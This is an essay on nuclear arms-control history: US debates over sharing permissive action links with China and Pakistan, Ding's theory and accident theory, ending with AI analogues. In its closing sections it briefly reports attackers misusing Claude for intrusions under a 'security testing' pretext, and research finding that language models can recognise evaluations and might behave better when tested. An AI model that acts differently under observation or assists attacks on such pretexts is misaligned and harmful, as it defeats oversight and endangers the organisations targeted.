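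An exchange that grows while the two countries' weapons engineers meet less often is a bad sign for a government that hopes to share a complex device eventually. Even if the workshops go well, the engineers may not get to know each other.

Language differences slowed the work. Chinese usually has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as Russian does with *bezopasnost*. American and Chinese scientists did not publish a joint glossary of nuclear security terms until 2008, long after the laboratory exchange had ended.

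In 1996 the Americans proposed working with China to analyse seismic signals from mining explosions, so that monitors would not mistake the explosions for nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because, according to Prindle, it was worried about accidentally revealing information that would let others work out the power of past tests. Agnew's rock cores suggest that this worry was reasonable.

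### Visitors from intelligence

The Chinese hosts also knew that some of their American guests worked in intelligence. In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Hecker writes that their hosts recognised only two of them, John and Adele Hopkins, as full weapons scientists. The other three had some background in nuclear weapons but were associated with analysing foreign weapons programmes.

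One of the three, Danny Stillman, led the intelligence division at Los Alamos from 1978 to 1992, according to *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman* (2001), a court filing in his dispute with the government over a book. Coll (2001) reports in *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs*, a *Washington Post* article, that Stillman made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999. He visited nearly all of the country's secret nuclear weapons facilities and collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists who worked there.

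China let him in, Hecker thinks, because its scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories organised research, which would be useful for much longer than any particular secret. Chinese leaders may also have wanted the United States to see that their weapons worked. Both purposes could justify a tour of a test site, but not a frank discussion of how a Chinese warhead might fail.

Access was also unequal. In February 1994 Chinese weapons scientists visited the three American laboratories and asked to see the Nevada test site, in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur. The Department of Energy refused. A safety exchange can continue despite some intelligence gathering, since both governments expect it, but Chinese officials learned from this refusal that the Americans would not accept the same exposure they had asked of China.

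### The Cox report

The exchange had begun to move closer to the weapons when it ended. By the spring of 1998 the Chinese academy had agreed to a project on tracking and monitoring nuclear transport, due to start that November. Russian and American engineers had built trust by working on much the same subject.

In 1995 a Chinese informant brought the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American submarine warhead. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China to improve its rockets. That October the committee broadened its inquiry to include the weapons laboratories. Its report, published in May 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and could use it in its own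 warheads.

By then the *New York Times* had reported suspicions about a Los Alamos scientist, and the government had fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and received an apology from the judge. Hecker nevertheless considers Lee's security violations egregious.

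The Chinese government responded with a demonstration for the press. *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data* (Laris, 1999) describes a man in Beijing downloading technical details of American warheads from an American website. This was good publicity but a poor rebuttal, because finding some details online did not mean that all the information China held was public.

Two groups of American experts examined the report more carefully. Scholars at Stanford University found that it got some important facts wrong and reached conclusions that its evidence did not support. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of the CIA, agreed with the committee that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than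 to copy American ones. It also said that scientific contacts could help with safety and with command and control, and asked for a separate assessment of their risks and benefits.

The dates also make it hard to blame the formal exchange for the W88 leak. The informant approached the CIA in 1995, and the first workshops of the exchange took place in 1996. The dates do not rule out the less structured visits of the previous fifteen years as a source. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the exchange, objects that the committee implied that American and Chinese scientists were meeting without controls, when elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning. Hecker even thinks the controls were too strict. He ran Los Alamos until 1997 and has an obvious interest in defending its record, but the Jeremiah panel, which did not share that interest,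 also warned against ending scientific contacts.

American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the American laboratories. The United States had refused to share PALs several years before the Cox report, but the report ended the meetings that might have made a later offer practical.

### Two conditions in a letter

In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume work with the American laboratories. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese nuclear weapons research, made it a condition that a senior American official write that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

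Linton Brooks, who ran the American agency responsible for the weapons laboratories, could get his colleagues to agree that the laboratories' exchanges with China had been legal. They would not sign a statement that the exchanges had been beneficial, because the Cox report had convinced many of them that only China had gained. Brooks eventually told Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, that the Chinese would have to get over it.

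Hu explained why they could not. The Chinese public had known little about its weapons scientists until the Cox report, and then many people believed the accusation that the scientists had succeeded by stealing. Some scientists felt that even their families and friends looked down on them. Qian wanted the letter partly to restore their reputations. American officials saw the exchange as a question of secrets and benefits, and did not realise how much the word "beneficial" mattered to the people they needed to work with.

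Cooperation with civilian institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved protection at eleven facilities with radioactive materials. In 2014 Zhang argued for resuming the laboratory exchange with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). But neither government restored regular contact between the weapons laboratories.

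Hecker and his colleagues suggested in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, though they offered this only as an opinion. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began cooperating in 1992, and in 2020 the head of the Chinese academy wrote to the two main Russian institutes about their continuing cooperation. The Russian publications that Hecker reviewed are mostly about science relevant to weapons and seldom mention safety or security. If Russian engineers did explain a PAL to China, it got the technology despite the American refusal, which protected only American secrets.

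### Fences for Pakistan

After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Clinton administration debated whether to share security techniques with it. The administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons, so helping to guard them would have looked like accepting them. In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf seized power. Jeffrey Lewis recalls on Arms Control Wonk that a friend wrote in a newspaper that year that the coup showed why the United States should declassify basic information about PALs.

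After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States prepared to invade Afghanistan, Pakistan's neighbour, and American officials feared that the Taliban would try to obtain Pakistani weapons. By then the Bush administration had given up on disarming Pakistan. Sanger and Broad report that many nuclear experts in the government wanted to offer PALs, but a legal analysis found that supplying even protective equipment to Pakistan's weapons programme would violate American and international law.

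The administration then gave Pakistan protective equipment, spending almost $100 million over six years on a secret programme to secure the country's nuclear material, warheads and laboratories. The money paid for fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detectors and the training of Pakistani staff in the United States. It also went towards a training centre in Pakistan, which was unfinished when the story appeared in November 2007. Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security* cites an earlier *Washington Post* report that mentioned intrusion detectors and identification systems.

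All of this equipment could protect a warhead without anyone explaining what was inside it. But Pakistan often would not let American officials see how or where it was using the equipment, because that could have revealed where its weapons were or how much bomb fuel it was making. A former official told the *Times* that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

Pakistan's Foreign Office described the cooperation more modestly, as "rudimentary training and ideas", and said that the equipment for tracing nuclear material was basic and meant to stop smuggling through ports, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). It added that Pakistan's "red lines" had always protected its control and safety procedures. The government had good reason to play down foreign involvement in its most prized weapons, and American officials had good reason to tell reporters that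 they had helped to secure them. The American figure for spending and the Pakistani description of access may be closer to the truth.

### The design or the concept

American and Pakistani officials also disagreed about what help with a lock should involve. The Americans wanted to know how Pakistan's weapons were designed, while the Pakistanis wanted to hear only about the general concept behind the lock.

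The Americans had a sound technical reason. An adviser who does not know the firing system may recommend a lock that a thief could bypass with a piece of wire.

Pakistan had an equally sound reason to refuse. Its weapons were meant to deter India, which had much larger conventional forces, and a description of the weapons' weak points would have helped India if it leaked. It would also have helped the United States to seize or disable the weapons if it ever decided to. Pakistani officers suspected that the programme's real purpose was to find out how to do this.

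The general concept of PALs was easy to give, but by 2001 Pakistan hardly needed it. Americans had been describing PALs in public for almost forty years. Any competent weapons engineer could have read about them, but Pakistan lacked help with the details.

As a middle course, American engineers could have taught Pakistanis how to attack a lock using an invented firing system that belonged to neither country. The Pakistanis could then have applied the method to their own design in private. This would have taught them less than joint work on a real warhead, and American lawyers might still have objected to the best examples, but each side would have had to reveal less.

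Pakistan fits Ding's argument about trust between engineers well, because its weapons engineers had never worked with the Americans. It does not prove the argument, because the lawyers had already ruled out sharing PALs. Even if they had allowed it, the dispute over designs would probably still have stopped the transfer. China is weaker evidence, because Washington refused to share PALs before anyone could find out whether the engineers trusted one another enough.

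### The fear of a kill switch

Pakistani officials also suspected that an American device in their warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons. Nobody has published evidence that the Americans planned one. But a permissive action link (PAL) is an unusually good place to hide such a feature, since it is designed to prevent a weapon from working. A supplier would only have to add another condition for locking the weapon, such as a secret code, a radio signal or a date.

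The recipient cannot rule out a hidden trigger by testing. If the trigger is a twelve-digit number, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Engineers can open the device and inspect its circuits, but a small change to a chip is difficult to find. Stronger protection against tampering keeps thieves out better, but it also makes inspection harder, so the recipient has more difficulty trusting the device.

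Pakistan could also see why the United States might want a kill switch. Musharraf wrote in his memoir that the Americans dreaded an extremist government taking over after him. An ordinary PAL offers no protection against that, because anyone with the codes can unlock the weapons, and a new government would inherit the codes. Only a feature that let an outsider block the weapons would have addressed this fear, so it was hard for American officials to convince Pakistan that they did not want one.

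Building the lock in Pakistan would have removed most of the danger of hidden hardware. A suspicious officer might still worry that American advice contained a deliberate flaw, but Pakistani engineers could check an idea more easily than a sealed device. A recipient that asks for the concept but refuses the equipment may be signalling how much foreign involvement it can accept. The giver should take this seriously before spending years improving its offer of hardware.

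### How much the treaty and readiness mattered

The treaty was a stronger argument against helping Pakistan, which it treats as a non-nuclear-weapon state, than against helping China. But the government applied the law less strictly to equipment outside the weapon than to devices inside it. Although its lawyers objected even to protective gear, the administration found a way to pay for fences and detectors that guarded warheads.

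Agnew thought the lawyers were talking nonsense. Many of the experts who agreed with him were weapons scientists who had spent their careers thinking about accidents and theft, whereas State Department officials had to defend the treaty to other governments. Legal arguments probably decided the matter in Pakistan's case, at least on the American side. In China's case, they look more like a convenient way to refuse something officials already considered dangerous.

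Sanger and Broad report that the United States withheld PALs from Pakistan because of the law, Pakistani suspicion, and the risk of revealing American technology. Readiness seems to have mattered less, although Pakistan had a small arsenal and said that it kept its warheads apart from their delivery systems. Risk compensation is most worrying in that situation.

Withholding American locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), did not stop Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons that need to be close to the front. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, in response to Indian plans for a rapid conventional attack. The missile would have to move forward early in a war to be useful, and its crews might lose contact with headquarters. PALs might have encouraged Pakistan to rely more on such weapons, but they might also have made the missile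 less dangerous once it left its base.

### Chinese and Pakistani controls today

China used to keep most of its nuclear warheads in central storage, away from its missiles. This limited what a disobedient missile crew could do, but the practice is changing. In its December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. It also judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 long-range missiles into new silos and was working towards being able to launch them on warning of an attack. A missile in a silo does not necessarily carry a warhead, but there would be no time to bring warheads from a depot if the missiles had to launch within minutes.

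China therefore has more need of locks than it did when its engineers approached Agnew. China says that only its central leadership can order nuclear use. Public sources do not make clear whether its newer warheads have coded locks, or how good any such locks are. Hecker believes that all Chinese nuclear sites now protect nuclear material much better, partly because the weapons laboratories learned from the civilian institutes that worked with Americans. But he admits that Americans could no longer observe the weapons laboratories directly after 1999.

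Loyalty has also become a concern again. President Xi Jinping replaced the leaders of the missile force in 2023, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general in the body that commands the armed forces. Chinese authorities usually describe such cases as corruption, and the cases are not evidence that anyone might misuse a nuclear weapon. But a state that distrusts so many of its generals has a strong reason to want controls that do not depend on their loyalty.

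Pakistan has about 170 warheads, according to independent estimates, and probably still stores most or all of them separately from their missiles and aircraft. Its officials have said for years that the weapons have coded locks of Pakistani design and that any use requires more than one person. Outsiders have not been able to verify this. If it is true, Pakistan avoided the risk of a hidden kill switch in a foreign device by building its own locks, though it may have missed faults that more experienced engineers would have found.

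During four days of fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said none was scheduled. Foreign governments had to decide whether this was confusion, a deliberate signal to India, or a real step towards using the weapons, and they could not have worked that out from knowing that the warheads had locks.

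In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to create a new commander for its strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. This gives the army more formal influence over nuclear weapons it already largely controlled. It may also make the chain of command clearer, but a coded lock can only enforce the decisions of the people at the top of that chain.

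## Checking whether sharing reduced the danger

Pakistan's claim that its warheads have coded locks illustrates a general difficulty. A government that helps a rival knows what it gave, but it seldom sees what happened afterwards. To show that the help reduced the danger, it would have to establish five things:

1. The rival's engineers received the knowledge or equipment.
2. The rival adopted the device on weapons in service.
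3. Crews and commanders used it properly.
4. The rival did not take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit.
5. The remaining risk was lower than it would have been without help.

Moderate doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the result. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the first step holds. Assuming each earlier step holds, the analyst is 80% sure of the second, 70% of the third, 80% of the fourth and 50% of the fifth. The chance that all five hold is then about 20%.

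### From delivery to daily use

The rival's receipt of the technology is the easiest step to prove because the giver has its own shipping records and workshop attendance lists. If the giver only published an idea, the best evidence is a question from the rival's engineers that shows they understood it.

Official statements are weak evidence of adoption, since a state with unlocked weapons has as much reason to claim locks as a state that has them. A statement is more believable if it goes against the state's interests, for instance by admitting that older warheads still lack the device. Technical papers are evidence of work in progress. *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* is evidence that Russian engineers developed a monitor, but not that army trucks carry it.

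Defectors can expose a false official account. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet biologist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed a much larger biological weapons programme than Western governments had suspected. But defectors know only part of a programme, their knowledge goes out of date, and they may exaggerate to please their hosts.

The best evidence comes from an inspector who sees the device on a weapon, but that is also the access a rival has most reason to refuse. The Stimson Center reports that the Russian defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which looks after warheads, at first accepted American security equipment but insisted on shipping it to the sites and installing it itself. It was not yet ready to discuss those sites with Americans. The Americans could count what they had delivered, but they had to trust the Russians about whether it reached the sites and was installed.

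Proper use is even harder to confirm, because an installed lock may provide no protection. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the launch-enabling codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later denied ever using such a code. Americans still disagree about their own missiles, so a foreign inspector has little hope of learning how a rival's crews handle their codes. The inspector could ask to watch a drill with a dummy weapon, but the crew might follow the rules only because it was being watched.

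### Readiness and the missing comparison

Satellite images can show whether a rival has become readier to use its weapons by revealing new silos, missiles leaving their garrisons, and vehicles moving between depots and bases. The images are fairly strong evidence of what changed, but they provide little evidence of the reason.

China shows the risk of reading too much into such changes. Hecker describes its shift from a small, simple force to a larger and readier one, which happened even though the United States had refused to share permissive action links (PALs). If Washington had shared them in 1994, critics could now cite China's new silos as proof that locks make a rival more reckless.

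The final step is to compare the rival's risk of an accidental detonation with what it would have been without the help. This difference cannot be estimated from accident statistics, because no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. An arsenal of 200 warheads that has gone 25 years without a detonation has a clean record of 5,000 weapon-years. By a standard statistical rule, zero events in *n* trials rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 ÷ *n*. Here that is one detonation per 1,700 weapon-years, or one every eight years for the whole arsenal. A clean record of that length therefore cannot rule out even a very high risk, let alone show that a new lock has halved a small one.

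Near misses are more common but ambiguous. Analysts can read a false alarm caught in time as evidence that the system works or that it nearly failed. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, called this "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase quoted in a Hudson Institute paper. Similarly, a rise in reported incidents after a transfer could mean that handling has worsened or that crews are reporting more honestly.

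Nobody can count the accidents that a lock prevented, so a judgement about locks has to rest on engineering analysis of the device and case studies of how states received it. The effects of other nuclear assistance are easier to study because researchers can count the states that started weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 article in *International Security*, for example, used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that peaceful help encourages weapons programmes.

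### Ding's four cases

Ding offers the most systematic comparison of such cases. His article draws on 20 interviews and archival records to test whether complex devices, unlike simple ones, require sustained technical cooperation. The four cases fill three of the four possible combinations:

| | Little technical cooperation | Sustained technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Soviet Union, early 1960s: shared | No case |
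| Complex technology | China, 1990s: withheld; Pakistan, after 1998: withheld | Russia, 1990s and 2000s: shared |

No case combines a simple device with engineers who already work together, but this gap does little harm, since any theory would expect sharing to be easy there. The argument depends on two comparisons. Russia differs from China and Pakistan in how much its engineers had worked with Americans, and the Soviet Union of the early 1960s differs from China and Pakistan in how simple the technology was. The interviews and archives help to show whether the obstacle Ding describes, or something else, held back the people involved.

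With only four cases, several explanations can fit equally well. The United States is the giver in all of them, so American secrecy law and American rivalries affect every result. A French or Russian government might face different obstacles.

Another weakness in comparing the Soviet Union with the later cases is that the states needed different kinds of help. All three could have used a PAL, but the United States gave the Soviet Union only the concept, whereas China and Pakistan needed details. The Kennedy administration would surely have refused to hand over drawings of even simple circuits in 1962, so the result may depend as much on the form of the help as on the complexity of the device.

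Ding's theory can account for part of this criticism, because a concept is enough only when the device is simple. By the 1990s the concept of a PAL was public and was no longer enough. But it would be more accurate to say that concepts, rather than simple devices, are easy to share.

China is the least informative case. Scientists on both sides wanted to discuss warhead safety, but the State Department kept it off the agenda. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Ding considers these political and proliferation concerns insufficient as an explanation. The Cox report then ended the exchange before it could test the theory.

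A defender of the theory could reply that mistrust in Washington came partly from limited contact, whereas a series of small projects with Russia had reassured officials on both sides. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because low cooperation then becomes both a cause of the refusal and a result of the same mistrust.

The success with Russia may have come more from the Soviet collapse than from trust. Russia's weapons institutes needed money, and the American government feared that warheads or plutonium might go missing. Hecker expected to find similar turmoil in China's nuclear complex in 1994 but did not find it. So the two cases differ in how urgently help was needed, as well as in how well the engineers knew each other.

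American and Soviet engineers began measuring explosions together in 1988, three years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so the collapse did not create the relationship. Money did not bring quick progress on sensitive subjects either, since the laboratories took years to hold a formal workshop on dismantling warheads. The collapse explains why both governments wanted to cooperate, and Ding's argument about trust helps explain the order in which the subjects came up.

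It is less clear that the laboratories shared anything as complex as the theory requires. In *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), edited by Hecker, one participant recalls vetting projects for an international science centre. He considered the work on warhead safety and security important and "not too sensitive to allow us to cooperate". If officials on both sides chose projects this way, the Russian record shows that long acquaintance helps with moderately sensitive work, but not that rivals can share a late-model PAL.

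The case of Pakistan best supports Ding's theory, because the theory predicts the dispute over weapon designs, which the legal ban on sharing PALs does not explain.

Britain would have been a useful addition. Its weapons engineers worked more closely with the Americans than any other country's did, yet Britain declined PALs. Its refusal does not refute Ding's theory, which concerns whether a transfer is feasible. But it means that a government could build decades of trust, offer a good device and still fail at the second of the five steps.

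Published responses have so far applied the lesson more than tested it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links (PALs) and concludes that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from Russia and Pakistan, since the Kennedy administration had hardly any such contact before it shared the idea of the PAL with the Soviet Union.

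A better test would examine a case in which a country other than the United States provided the help. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes have worked together since 1992, longer than the American laboratories worked with either. If Russian archives showed that this contact led to help with complex locks, Ding's theory would gain its first strong support from outside the United States. If China had asked for such help and never received it, the theory's supporters would have to explain why thirty years of cooperation were not enough.

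On the present evidence, Ding has identified a real obstacle that earlier accounts neglected, but has not shown that it usually decides the outcome. A government planning to share a complex device should treat contact between engineers as necessary, but not expect it to overcome a legal ban or a recipient's indifference. The theory also covers only the transfer, so even if it is entirely right, it does not show whether the recipient's weapons became safer.

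### When the safeguard causes the accident

A safety device can work as designed, with a careful crew, and still add to the danger. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the general argument in *Normal Accidents*, which points out that many accidents have begun in the safety devices themselves. In 1966 a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

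Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone has time to understand the first. A new safeguard adds connections between parts, so it can create more unforeseen interactions while solving another problem.

Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons. His *Limits of safety* argues that complexity and tight coupling limit safety, and adds that safety is also limited because people inside the organisation have interests that keep them from learning from accidents. It warns that extra safety devices often bring hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several protections at once. Sagan expected new nuclear states to face even greater risks than the United States had.

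The bomber that crashed near Thule in January 1968 shows how this can happen. Its crew was monitoring an early-warning radar in Greenland so that, if the radar fell silent, they could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber carried four nuclear bombs. If it had crashed into the radar, or if one of its bombs had exploded there, American commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, roughly as they would have expected at the start of a Soviet attack.

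People can also be the common cause. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan argued that more guards at nuclear sites may produce less security. Every new guard is a possible insider, guards may relax because they count on each other, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance each year that thieves try to enter a site, each guard independently fails to stop them half the time, and each guard has a one-in-10,000 chance a year of helping thieves succeed. With six guards, the annual risk of theft is about one in 1,300. With twenty, it rises to about one in 500, almost all of it from guards helping thieves.

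*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real sites have too many guards. Arms Control Wonk (2009) applied the same idea to Pakistan, warning of what might happen if it set up a second arsenal outside its normal depots. Hiding some warheads elsewhere could protect them from a raid, but it would also require more guards, more journeys and more people who know where the weapons are.

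This objection is strongest against devices that send signals, depend on operators or have to work with many other parts. For example, a foreign monitor that raises false alarms could lead guards to move warheads unnecessarily. The objection is much weaker against a part that melts in a fire and breaks the firing circuit, because that part needs no power, message or decision. A state sharing technology that is worried about complexity should therefore favour passive devices and ask the recipient's engineers to look for unwanted interactions, since only they know the rest of the weapon.

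In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan supported help with storage security, safer weapon designs and personnel screening, as long as the help did not make forces readier for use.

### Organisations and their habits

The opposing school, high-reliability theory, holds that some organisations run dangerous technology safely for long periods because their leaders put safety first, their staff train constantly, they keep backups, and people at every level report mistakes. Purcell's review *The Limits of Safety* describes how Sagan's 1993 book sets this theory against Perrow's. The two schools disagree about how far good habits can compensate for complexity, but both treat the organisation as part of the safety system.

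American experience shows how much those habits matter. In August 2007 an Air Force crew at Minot in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised. The rules required several people to check the missiles, and none of them did so properly. No lock had failed, and the warheads' built-in devices still protected against an accidental explosion, but this hardware could not prevent the crew's mistake.

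Safety devices also reach the field only if an organisation wants them there. In *On the Brink*, his review for The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, Sagan credits Sandia engineers with getting new safety devices into the arsenal despite opposition from senior Air Force officers. He adds that they had to fight a tendency to cover up failures. A rival that has no such engineers, or silences them, may leave the same devices in storage.

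Habits are much harder to share than devices. NTI (2026) reports one researcher's finding that states cannot successfully adopt international best practice unless they understand their own cultural context and adapt to it where necessary. Hecker had a similar experience in China. When he raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they said it was not a problem there, and it took several visits and workshops to persuade them to prepare for it. He also remembers lax or non-existent security at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing in 1994, and says he saw a dramatic change over about 40 later visits to China. Repeated visits by the same expert are better evidence than an official statement, but Hecker helped bring about the change he describes, and civilian sites may not resemble weapons depots.

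According to Schmidt Sciences, Ding's later research, on civil aviation and nuclear power in China, starts from what he calls a "remarkable safety record". Airlines operate millions of flights and report their accidents, so a researcher can tell whether better habits have led to fewer crashes. Researchers can't easily do this for weapons organisations, which keep their accidents secret and have too few of them to compare.

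Hardware sometimes matters at least as much as culture. Whether crews use a lock properly depends on their habits, but a lock is most valuable when those habits fail. A giver should try to share both the hardware and the habits, and could begin by describing its own mistakes and asking what the rival has learned from similar ones. The answers would be better evidence of proper use than a count of installed devices, but they would be hard to get because, as Sagan noted, new nuclear states may fear that such conversations will reveal their weaknesses to the United States.

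## AI methods that could serve as safety devices or locks

In 2020 Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. He described his work there on the podcast Eye on AI (2020), where he talked about cooperation with allies. But a country gains at least as much when its rivals have a lock against unauthorised use as when its allies do.

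NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's 2021 final report, advised the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to fund features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. The commissioners added that the United States might share such features with Russia and China. They cited as precedent the permissive action link (PAL), which they believed the United States had shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. It had actually shared only the concept, about ten years earlier. The commissioners also admitted that AI may have no equivalent of a PAL, meaning a technology that makes accidental or unauthorised escalation less likely without making the AI system much better at fighting.

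Five years later, no government has announced a finished device of this kind. The commission had more success in urging the United States to declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, President Trump had not rescinded that agreement. His government agreed to official talks with China on AI after the Beijing summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials treat the 2024 agreement as only a starting point. It is a rule, or a "you may not" in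 McNaughton's terms, rather than the "you can not" that Matheny had asked for.

### How military AI goes wrong

The simplest accident is a misclassification. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had seconds to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Patriot ran on conventional software, but a program that has learned to recognise targets from examples can make the same mistake. NSCAI hopes that such programs will make fewer mistakes than people do. It cites a study in which misidentified targets accounted for about half the incidents where American forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan.

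A classifier that passes its tests may still fail in unfamiliar conditions. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program that searched images for missiles, according to Defense One. When the viewing angle changed, he said, the program was right perhaps a quarter of the time, yet its reported confidence was 90%.

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes American marines who had to approach a robot trained to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the robot detected none of them. AI Frontiers reports that recent Chinese wargames have included practice in deceiving an opponent's AI.

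If an enemy tricks a weapon into hitting the wrong target, that is still accidental use, because nobody in charge of the weapon chose to cause the harm. But engineers cannot assess the risk of deception as they assess the risk of fire, because an enemy looks for weak points and tries again. A failure rate from last year's tests may therefore be far too low this year.

Someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does, can run the model without its owner's consent or retrain it to drop its restrictions. An insider or customer can also misuse a model without stealing anything. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The group had told Claude that the work was legitimate security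 testing.

### Tests and adversarial training

A test suite is a collection of cases with known right answers. Engineers first write down where and why people will use the system, then gather cases that match. They run the system on these cases, sort the failures by type, and restrict the system to conditions in which it did well. They must repeat this after every change, since retraining a model to fix one fault can create another.

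The American military's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing of this kind. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of an American intelligence agency argues that the military should accredit each model only for specific uses. A model that summarises reports well may be useless at identifying tanks.

Engineers can test AI far more often than they can test nuclear weapons. By the statistical rule used earlier for clean records, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure. A computer can classify that many images in a day, but it is harder to find that many images that resemble the next war. AI Frontiers points out that data from Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to today's conflicts, let alone future ones. A test without failures is therefore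 evidence of reliability only in conditions like those tested.

Language models complicate testing because they can often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that can tell the difference might behave better in tests than in real use.

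Adversarial training tries to make a model robust, meaning that it keeps working when inputs are unusual or someone has manipulated them. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a training example, such as a picture of a truck.
2. Search for a small change that makes the model give the wrong answer.
3. Train the model on the changed picture with the right answer.
4. Search again, because the improved model will have different weaknesses.

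In mathematical terms, ordinary training chooses the weights *θ* that make the average error on the examples small. Adversarial training chooses the *θ* that makes the average of the worst error small, where "worst" covers every change *δ* up to a fixed size *ε*:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of error(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is the picture and *y* is the right answer. The training gives no protection against changes beyond the limit *ε*. A fir-tree costume is a much larger change than a slight alteration to each pixel.

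The results are modest even within the limit. In one standard task, a model sorts small pictures into ten categories after an attacker has altered them slightly. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues set a record with a model that sorted about 74% correctly. The same model got about 94% right without an attacker, and people get about 90% right on the altered pictures. Researchers have worked on this toy problem for more than ten years.

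Defences for language models have done worse against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had stopped almost every attack in their original tests. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and broke through most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had made the error of using attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Sandia avoided this error in the 1960s by having one group of engineers attack what another had designed.

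### Handing unfamiliar readings to a person

If a model cannot handle every input, it may help to detect the ones it has not learned to handle. A detector scores each reading by how much it differs from the training data. Readings that score below a threshold go to the model as usual, and those above it go to a human operator while the weapon holds fire or the vehicle slows down. The model's own confidence is a poor score, as General Simpson's example shows, so engineers often use patterns inside the model or compare several models.

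Suppose a surveillance system takes 10,000 readings in a ten-hour shift and 1% of them are unfamiliar. Its detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar readings and raises a false alarm on 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Handed to the operator | Left to the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
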